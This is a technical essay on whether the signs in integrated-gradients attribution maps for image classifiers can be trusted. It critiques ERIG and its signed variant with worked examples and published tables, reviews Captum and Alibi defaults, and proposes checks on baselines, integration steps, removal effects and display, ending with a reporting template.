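For F = 2x₁ − x₂, from (0,0) to (1,1), integrated gradients give attributions of 2 and −1, which match the effects of removing each input. IDGI gives 0.8 and 0.2, and ERIG with τ = 3 gives 0.73 and 0.27. Both make x₂'s attribution positive, although increasing x₂ always lowers the output. ERIG also violates the dummy property, because it gives 0.16 of the rise in output to a third input that the model ignores.

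For |x₁ − x₂|, both squared derivatives equal 1, so IDGI and ERIG attribute 0.005 to each feature at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). The signs are stable, but setting either feature back to zero raises the output by almost 1. A user who expected removing a feature with a positive attribution to lower the output would be wrong about both features.

The temperature τ has no universal scale. Expressing a probability in percent instead of as a fraction multiplies every derivative by 100, which has the same effect on the weights as dividing τ by 10,000. The paper reports tests of temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 and uses 3, at which the maps were stable and still ranked and located pixels well.

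### Why are the ERIG maps so stable?

The paper bounds the change in the map for a small perturbation δ:

‖ERIG(x + δ) − ERIG(x)‖ ≤ (L_f + ½·L_g·‖x − x′‖) × (1 + R) × ‖δ‖

R = L_f²·L_g·‖x − x′‖ / [2τ·(L_f + ½·L_g·‖x − x′‖)]

L_f and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of the model and its gradient. The first bracket bounds the effect of the changed output along the path, and R adds the effect of the changed weights. A higher temperature reduces R because the weights then respond less to the gradient. ReLU networks have no L_g, so the paper applies the theorem to a smoothed copy of the network.

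If both constants are 1 and the baseline is 10 units from the input, the expression in brackets equals 6. At τ = 3, R is 0.28 and the limit is 7.7 times the length of the perturbation. At τ = 30, the limit is still 6.2 times that length.

This bound does not show that ERIG is more stable than integrated gradients. The split used for a single attribution also gives a bound for the integrated-gradients map of (L_f + ½·L_g·d) × ‖δ‖, where d is the largest displacement of any single feature. Since d is at most ‖x − x′‖, this bound is never higher than the one for ERIG. In the example, it is 1.5 if no feature moves by more than 1.

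A simpler explanation for ERIG's low maximum sensitivity is that it divides the output almost equally among all the pixels. A list of 150,528 equal weights has a length of only 0.0026, whereas the proof allows any length up to 1. Two published numbers suggest that the weights are nearly equal. On ResNet101, the relative input stability is 1.07, about the value an exactly equal split would give. The paper's estimate of the noise between neighbouring pixels implies a typical fluctuation of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If the output rises by 0.9, the average attribution per pixel is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, several thousand times larger than that fluctuation.

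If the weights are exactly equal, every pixel's attribution has the same sign as the total change in output. The sign is then very stable but contains no information about the individual pixel.

The small differences between pixels still seem to contain information about the ranking. Removing pixels from the photographs in order of attribution left ResNet101 with an average confidence of 0.33 for ERIG and 0.39 for integrated gradients (the deletion score, where lower is better). Revealing pixels in the same order produced 0.49 for ERIG and 0.40 for integrated gradients (the insertion score, where higher is better).

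The paper also used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures in which researchers can remove one body part at a time. For each part, the test adds up the attributions inside it and compares the ranking of these sums with the drop in the logit after removing the part. The published scores correspond to these rank correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
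| IDGI | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ERIG | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Even when summed over whole body parts, integrated gradients only weakly predict how the parts rank by the effect of removing them. ERIG does better on all three networks, although some of its advantage may come from the size of the parts. With nearly equal weights, a larger part gets a larger sum, and removing a larger part may well change the output more.

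### Putting the gradient's sign back

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* also tests a signed variant of ERIG, which multiplies each weight by the sign of the feature's derivative. In the table, each arrow goes from the standard version to the signed one. Overlap compares the highlighted pixels with the object's outline, and pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the map correctly marks as object or background.

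| Network | Overlap | Pixel accuracy | Insertion score | Deletion score | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.31 | 0.33 → 0.70 | 0.000086 → 0.0042 | 1.07 → 41.6 |
| EfficientNet | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.60 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.000067 → 0.00072 | 1.27 → 16.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.31 | 0.36 → 0.70 | 0.00010 → 0.0013 | 2.20 → 21.2 |
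| ViT-Base | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.51 | 0.69 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.75 | 0.00030 → 0.00061 | 4.95 → 12.0 |
| EVA-02 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.80 | 0.000067 → 0.00045 | 1.60 → 10.2 |
| DeiT3 | 0.12 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.49 | 0.73 → 0.44 | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.000039 → 0.0080 | 0.76 → 10.2 |

Overlap improves on every network, but every other measure in the table gets worse. The paper says that the signed variant is still substantially more stable than integrated gradients. This is true for maximum sensitivity, but on ResNet101 the signed variant has a relative input stability of 41.6, which is worse than the 30.3 for integrated gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients has better relative input stability than the signed variant on five of the six networks.

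The paper attributes the results to cancellation. It argues that a pixel's derivative tends to keep the same sign along the path when the pixel is on the object, so the contributions add up, while in the background the sign keeps changing and the contributions cancel. The standard version adds up the strength of a pixel's influence regardless of direction, while the signed version gives larger attributions to pixels whose influence keeps the same direction. A background pixel whose direction varies can still affect the finished photograph, which would explain the worse insertion and deletion scores. Stability is worse because the sign of a derivative jumps when the derivative passes through zero.

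There is little published evidence for this explanation. The paper illustrates the cancellation with a diagram of hypothetical values and doesn't report how often the derivatives change sign on objects and in backgrounds. Kapishnikov and colleagues found correlated gradients on irrelevant pixels, which also counts against this explanation.

The improved overlap may also be weak evidence that the maps locate the object better. The test scales each map to between 0 and 1, marks the pixels above a threshold, and averages the result over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. In ResNet101's test, a map that marks almost nothing has a pixel accuracy of about 0.63, so the objects cover roughly 37 percent of the pixels. If every photograph had that share, a map of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.25 on overlap and 0.50 on pixel accuracy, close to the signed variant's 0.25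 and 0.52. Objects of varying size would lower the random map's overlap somewhat, but much of the improvement could come from marking more pixels.

The signed variant can also give attributions the wrong sign. For F = −x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output falls by 1 and integrated gradients give −1. The signed variant gives +1, because it multiplies the derivative's negative sign by the negative change in output. It also gives the wrong sign to a feature that decreases from baseline to input while the output rises. For F = 2x₁ − x₂, from (0,1) to (1,0), the fall in x₂ raises the output by 1, but the signed variant gives x₂ about −0.81.

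To agree in sign with integrated gradients at each step, a signed formula would need to multiply the sign of derivative times displacement by the absolute change in output. With a true black baseline and a steadily rising output, the published formula gives the same result, so the error matters only where the output falls or a pixel ends below its baseline value. But neither version satisfies completeness in general. For F = 2x₁ − x₂, from (0,0) to (1,1), both give attributions of 0.73 and −0.27, which add up to 0.46, although the output rises by 1.

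The results therefore don't support reading a negative value in the signed map as evidence against the class. The deletion test comes closest to checking this. If the most positive pixels supported the class, removing them first should quickly lower the confidence, but the signed variant has a worse deletion score than integrated gradients on all six networks. The paper doesn't report a test that removes the negative pixels separately.

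Low maximum sensitivity doesn't guarantee stable signs either. For |x₁ − x₂|, the signed variant attributes 0.005 to x₁ and −0.005 to x₂ at (1, 0.99), and the reverse at (0.99, 1). Both signs flip, although the attribution map changes by a Euclidean distance of only 0.014.

### Training the network differently

Instead of changing the formula, Bhusal and colleagues changed the network. They combined adversarial training with a block that blurs the network's internal activations. If A is the list of activation maps after an early layer, the block computes

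A + C(G(A))

G blurs each activation map with a Gaussian filter, and C is a learned layer that mixes the blurred maps at each position. Adding the original A preserves fine detail. The block is part of the network during both training and use, so integrated gradients explain the same model that makes the predictions.

They measured how concentrated the maps were with the Gini index, which is 0 when all features have equal attributions in magnitude and approaches 1 when a few features hold nearly everything. They also used a removal test in which a higher score means a better ranking. For integrated gradients, the results were:

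| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Gini index | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| FMNIST | Removal test | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Removal test | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ImageNette | Removal test | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

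The smoothing block preserved the concentration, and maps became even more similar under random noise, most clearly on ImageNette. The model with the block was 66.6 percent accurate on unperturbed ImageNette photographs, about 4 points lower than with adversarial training alone.

Whether smoothing repairs the loss of relative output stability is less clear. For CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues report 4.36 for the smoothed network in their main results but 4.16 in their comparison of filters. Ordinary training scored 4.25, so only one of these figures would mean that smoothing fully restores stability. The choice of filter also matters. On FMNIST, mean and median filters raised the value from 9.19 to 10.18 and 11.94, respectively, while on ImageNette they lowered it from 5.60 to 5.03 and 5.08.

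In one study, 65 graduate students rated plain gradient maps, not integrated gradients. The smoothed network's maps got the highest average ratings for sufficient information (3.33 out of 5, against 2.99 for adversarial training and 2.08 for ordinary training) and for trust (3.14, against 3.08 and 2.02). The study didn't measure whether the maps helped students predict the network's behaviour. The trust ratings also don't show that the signs were right, because people can trust a clear map with wrong signs.

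More concentrated maps don't necessarily have more reliable signs, because many of their pixels have relatively small attributions whose signs may be easy to flip. Training that lowers L_g makes the sign of a path-averaged gradient more stable only if it doesn't shrink that gradient by the same proportion.

Attribution regularization is meant to stabilize maps more directly by adding a penalty to the training loss, such as λ‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖², where λ sets the penalty's strength. Training can reduce this penalty without improving any signs. Dividing the output |x₁ − x₂| by ten shrinks the attributions at (1, 0.99) to 0.1 and −0.099 and cuts the penalty for moving to (0.99, 1) by 99 percent, but both signs still flip. Dividing all of a classifier's logits by ten doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy wouldn't reveal the rescaling. Penalizing the change relative to the map's length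 would prevent this, because dividing the output by ten leaves that ratio unchanged.

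## How should one choose the settings and check a signed map?

A negative region in an attribution map can come from the model, the baseline, too few integration steps or the plotting software. To tell these apart, a user can fix and test the settings one at a time, starting with the output, because every later check depends on it.

### Fix the output and write down the comparison

The same pixel can raise one output and lower another. Suppose a classifier has one input, x, and three classes, with logits 2x for "cat", 3x for "dog" and −5x for "fish". As x goes from 0 to 1, the cat logit rises by 2, the cat logit minus the dog logit falls by 1, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.333 to 0.269. Because x is the only input, each of these changes equals x's attribution for that output.

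Hentschel recommends centred logits, which are the logits minus their average over all classes. Centring removes anything the network adds equally to every logit, but it doesn't settle the sign here, because the three logits already average zero and the centred cat logit still rises by 2. The difference between the cat and dog logits is the natural output for explaining "why cat and not dog?", and the cat probability is the natural one for "why is the network this confident in cat?"

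Software can make this choice without the user noticing. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documents the method in an open-source library for PyTorch models. The user selects a class, and Captum explains whatever the model returns for it, a logit for some networks and a probability for others. Users can also supply a modified function that returns, for example, the difference between two logits. The example in Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, which documents a similar library called Alibi, uses class probabilities.

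The next step is to write the baseline as a question, such as "Why is the cat-minus-dog difference higher for this photograph than for a black image?" This can expose a bad choice early. Seldon gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes day from night. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution, even though darkness is probably the best evidence for night.

Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal as well as produce a near-zero output. They point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". With that image as the baseline, the attributions could reflect the microscope picture as well as the input.

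Finally, the user should specify the baseline on the same scale as the network's input. If the user doesn't supply a baseline, Captum and Alibi set every value to zero. After the usual standardisation for ImageNet, zero is the mean colour, and black is about −2.1 in the red channel, −2.0 in green and −1.8 in blue.

### Choose the number of steps

The 2017 formula samples the gradient at the end of each step. For F = −x₁ + 1.5·x₁·x₂, from (0,0) to (1,1), m steps give x₁ an attribution of −0.25 + 0.75/m, so one or two steps produce the wrong sign. With fifty steps, x₁ gets −0.235, but the attributions sum to 0.53 instead of 0.5, an error of 6 percent. At least 60 steps are needed to meet the 5 percent limit of Sundararajan and colleagues.

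Captum and Alibi use 50 points by default and place them by Gauss-Legendre quadrature. This rule spaces and weights the points unequally so that n points integrate any polynomial up to degree 2n − 1 exactly. A single point is enough for the example above. Much of this advantage disappears in a ReLU network because the derivative can jump along the line.

Captum returns the completeness error only if the user asks for it. One heuristic, from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, is to compare this error with the size of the output. But the output can be small even when individual attributions are large, because positive and negative attributions cancel.

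Doubling the number of steps is a more direct check on signs. In the earlier example F = x₁ − 1.5·x₁·x₂ + 1.5·x₃·x₄, the total is right with any number of steps, but x₁'s attribution is −0.125 with two steps, 0.063 with four and 0.156 with eight. The exact value is 0.25, so the error here halves with each doubling, and the latest change equals the remaining error. As a rule of thumb, a sign is numerically safe if the attribution is several times larger than its change at the last doubling.

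### Repeat with other baselines and slightly different inputs

Several baselines usually fit the written question. For "compared with an image that shows no object", they could be a mean colour and two widths of blur. The user should list them before looking at any map, to avoid keeping only those that give a convenient sign.

A pixel's displacement from a white baseline has the opposite sign to its displacement from a black one, so an attribution that flips sign between the two may reflect only that reversal. Saving the path-averaged gradient along with the attribution lets the user check this. Captum returns this gradient when the user turns off the option to multiply by the inputs. If the gradient is positive for every baseline, the user can report that brightening the pixel raises the output on average along these paths, even if the attribution flips.

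The next check keeps each baseline fixed and changes the input within a small radius, measured in brightness steps of 1/255. One step is about the precision of an ordinary image file, so a sign that flips at this radius means little. Larger radii, such as 2 and 8 steps, show how much the input can change before the sign flips. For each radius, the user records the sign-agreement rate under random changes and separately notes any changes that alter the predicted class.

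Random changes rarely include the worst case, but a targeted test of one region is possible. Let T be the region's total attribution. Moving every input value by the full radius r, each in the direction that pushes T towards zero, changes T by about

r × Σⱼ |∂T/∂xⱼ|

If this is well below |T|, the sign probably holds at that radius. For x₁ in the interaction example, the two derivatives are −0.25 and 0.75, so a radius of 0.1 moves the attribution from −0.25 to about −0.15, close to the exact value of −0.158. In a ReLU network, the user can replace ReLU with softplus to find the direction, then test the result on the original network.

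With four baselines and 100 steps, analysing one photograph and 50 perturbed copies of it takes 20,400 gradient calculations. This is practical for a few important images, but not for every prediction a system makes.

### Compare regions with their removal effects

The last check is to reset a region to its baseline value and see whether the output falls if the region's total attribution was positive, or rises if it was negative. The user should divide the image into regions before seeing the signs, because a region drawn around negative pixels has a negative total by construction.

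It also helps to add each region alone to the baseline and record the change in output. If this change and the removal effect have opposite signs, the region's effect on the output depends on what else is in the image, and no single sign describes it well.

The user keeps a sign if it is the same at every baseline, holds at the stated radius and matches the sign of the removal effect, and if the attribution's magnitude exceeds the numerical error. The user marks all other signs as undetermined. The user should decide beforehand how often a sign must hold, for example under 95 percent of random changes and every targeted one.

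Some signs will agree across all the checks by chance. If four baselines and one removal test gave independent random signs, all five would agree one time in 16, or in about three regions out of 50. Maps from similar baselines aren't independent, so chance agreement is probably more common than that.

### The audit on the interaction example

For F = −x₁ + 1.5·x₁·x₂ at the input (1,1), suppose the user accepts that x₁ is absent at 0 but is unsure which value of x₂ counts as absent. The baselines are (0,c), with four values of c. The third column of the table shows how much x₁'s attribution changes when the input value of x₂ varies between 0.9 and 1.1.

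| Baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Range for x₂ from 0.9 to 1.1 | Effect of adding x₁ alone to the baseline | Removal effect of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.25 | −0.325 to −0.175 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.25) | −0.0625 | −0.1375 to 0.0125 | −0.625 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.05 to 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.425 to 0.575 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the baseline (0,0), the attribution is negative and stays negative when x₂ changes by 0.1, which moves it by only 0.075. But across the four baselines, the attribution rises from −0.25 to 0.5, so a user who tested only (0,0) would miss that the sign depends on the baseline.

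The removal effect stays at 0.5 because it compares (1,1) with (0,1), and c appears in neither.

The audit therefore marks x₁ as undetermined, although −0.25 isn't wrong. Someone with a good reason to use (0,0) as the baseline can still report that x₁ has a negative attribution relative to it, as long as they also give the removal effect of +0.5.

For x₂, the attributions at the four baselines are 0.75, 0.5625, 0.375 and 0. The last is 0 because x₂ equals its baseline value there, and moving x₂ by 0.1 makes the attribution 0.075 or −0.075, depending on the direction. A baseline isn't useful for testing a feature's sign if the feature differs from it by less than the perturbation radius, so the user should leave that baseline out for that feature. The other three baselines all give positive attributions, and resetting x₂ to their values lowers the output by 1.5, 1.125 and 0.75, so the positive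 sign of x₂ passes the check.

### Limits of removal checks

Unfamiliar inputs can distort removal tests, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a hand-built network. In the retina network, for example, a black patch over a lesion's interior might look like a haemorrhage and so raise the predicted grade.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that a pixel's neighbours reveal much of its original value, so removing pixels one by one may hardly change the output even when the network relies on that part of the image. Removing whole regions reduces this problem but makes the image more unusual.

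Integrated gradients have a similar weakness, as the same article notes, because the images between the baseline and the photograph aren't natural either. The attribution and the removal effect could in principle agree because both reflect the network's behaviour on unnatural images.

Other ways to remove a region have their own drawbacks. According to Sarpong and Commey, a generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but someone then has to verify that model too. One can also remove the pixels from the training data and retrain the network so that the missing pixels are no longer unfamiliar, but the test then evaluates a different network. If the original relied on one of two correlated features, the retrained network can use the other and perform just as well, which would make a correct attribution look wrong.

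An ordinary removal test is more informative with two controls that take little compute: repeating it with several fills, such as black, a blur and the colour of the surroundings, and removing random patches of the same size. If removing a region raises the score by 0.03 but removing random patches changes it by between −0.05 and 0.04, the region's removal effect has no clear sign.

Despite these limits, removing part of an image can show that a map is misleading. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which the shade of grey in the top left corner encoded the correct answer. A simple edge detector produced a convincing map that followed the digit. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

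### Display choices that hide or create signs

Captum's plotting code sums the colour channels and then, by default, takes absolute values. The earlier pixel whose channels sum to −0.05 therefore appears as a faint 0.05, with no indication that the sum was negative. Captum's *Utilities* lists the alternatives: positive values only, negative values only, or both.

Captum scales each panel by its own values, so showing positive and negative attributions in separate panels can exaggerate the weaker side. If the positive attributions reach 1 and the negative ones only −0.01, the strongest negative pixel appears as dark as the strongest positive one. Plotting both signs in one panel puts them on the same scale.

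The scale can hide most of the negative evidence. Suppose a map has 1,000 pixels, five with an attribution of 50 and the rest with −0.5. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* caps its maps at the 99th percentile of pixels. The 99th percentile of the absolute values here is 0.5, so every pixel would appear at full strength, and a signed map would show five positive dots in a solid negative field. Captum sets its cap so that the largest values, accounting for 2 percent of the total magnitude, reach full strength. That cap is 50 here, so the negative pixels appear at 1 percent of full strength, almost white, although they add up to −497.5 and the positive ones to only 250.

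A colour scale can also make attributions appear to have the wrong sign. Many plotting programs stretch their colours from the smallest value to the largest. If attributions run from −0.2 to 0.8, the middle of a red-white-green scale falls at 0.3, and a pixel with an attribution of 0.1 looks red, as if it were negative. Captum avoids this by fixing white at zero. The map also needs a legend, because colour conventions vary. In the 2017 paper, red marks negative attributions in the retina map but positive ones in the questions given to a text classifier.

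Some display modes can't show signs. Captum and Seldon can't combine positive and negative values when they multiply the photograph by the map or use the map as transparency. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* describes a display for another library that blurs the map, combines the channels, and then by default shows only positive attributions.

Adding together the attributions of different regions can also hide their signs. If a lesion's edge totals 0.4 and its interior totals −0.3, the whole lesion totals 0.1. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately shows how much cancelled. In the final map, undetermined regions should have their own marking, such as grey hatching, because white suggests an attribution near zero.

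### Where the published advice disagrees

| Source | Output explained | Baseline for images | Steps and error | Signs and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues | score of the top class | black, with a score near zero | 20 to 300 steps, total within 5% | green and red in the retina map |
| Captum | whatever the model returns | zero unless the user chooses another | 50 points, error on request | absolute values by default |
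| Morasso and colleagues | probability of one of two classes | nearest realistic point on the decision boundary | no rule | displacement and path-averaged gradient read separately |
| Sarpong and Commey | stated by the user, a logit in their example | blurred or mean image | stated by the user, 200 steps in their example | every transformation stated |

Researchers disagree most sharply about the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the black image a natural choice, while Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images. Sarpong and Commey prefer blurred or mean images and claim that zero and mean baselines can disagree on the sign of most features. They cite *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* for both points, but that article doesn't name a best baseline or count sign disagreements.

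The baseline that Morasso and colleagues recommend can reverse the sign of the attributions' total. Suppose a user explains a class to which a two-class classifier gives a probability of 0.3. The attributions add up to about 0.3 with a baseline score near zero, but to −0.2 with the recommended baseline, where the probability is 0.5.

Hentschel prefers to average over many neutral inputs. When an audit or a regulator needs a single baseline, he suggests the neutral input closest to the average of the data, whereas Morasso and colleagues use the one closest to the input under study. Hentschel's choice gives every case the same baseline, which makes attributions easier to compare between cases, but that baseline can fall in a region with few real examples.

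An attribution's sign can depend on whether one uses the neutral point closest to the data average as the baseline or averages over neutral inputs. For F = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with a data average of (0, 0) and a neutral output of 2, the closest neutral point is about (−0.37, 0.13). At the input (−0.2, 0.2), that baseline gives x₂ an attribution of 0.07, while averaging over neutral inputs gives −0.24.

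*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* states that users need to choose the baseline carefully, but Captum uses a default if they don't choose one.

The checklist by Sarpong and Commey is the most complete of these guides. It has ten items:

1. the model and the output
2. the features and how the map displays them
3. the baseline
4. what counts as an absent feature
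5. the path and number of steps
6. the axioms the method satisfies
7. the approximation error and random seeds
8. a sanity check with randomised weights or data
9. one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known failures that may apply

A study can meet all ten items and still report unreliable signs, because the checklist requires only one baseline and no count of sign flips. The checklist's sample report for integrated gradients lists a blurred baseline, an integration error below 1 percent compared with 2,000 steps, and a maximum sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02. It omits whether the map is signed, which the second item requires. It also omits the scale of the radius, which is about five brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1 but only about one after standardisation.

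For ReLU networks, integrated gradients can be discontinuous in the input, as |x₁ − x₂| shows, although Sarpong and Commey list the method as continuous in their table of axioms. The randomised-weights check can mislead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* constructs digit images with scattered noise whose brightness encodes the answer, and an accurate network and an untrained one produce similar maps for them.

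When two maps disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and features, then comparing the baselines, and finally measuring each map's numerical error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a disagreement between methods.

### A short reporting template

The template adds the missing sign checks to the checklist. The entries on the right are for the interaction example.

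| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model, input and output | F = −x₁ + 1.5·x₁·x₂ at (1,1), where the output is 0.5 |
| Question | Why is the output 0.5 here and 0 when x₁ is absent? |
| Baselines, on the model's scale | (0,c) with c = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 |
| Integration | Gauss-Legendre, 50 points; no change at 100 points |
| Input changes | x₂ varied by up to 0.1, with x₁ and the baseline fixed |
| Removal | one feature at a time, reset to its baseline value |
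| Display | signed numbers, without scaling or clipping |
| Signs that survive | x₂ positive, from 0.375 to 0.75 (c = 1 can't test it) |
| Undetermined | x₁, from −0.25 to 0.5, with a removal effect of 0.5 |

For a photograph, the user would also state how the regions were chosen, the fills used for removal, the effect of removing random patches, and the share of the map's total magnitude in undetermined regions. If that share is large, a table of the few remaining regions may be more useful than a coloured map.
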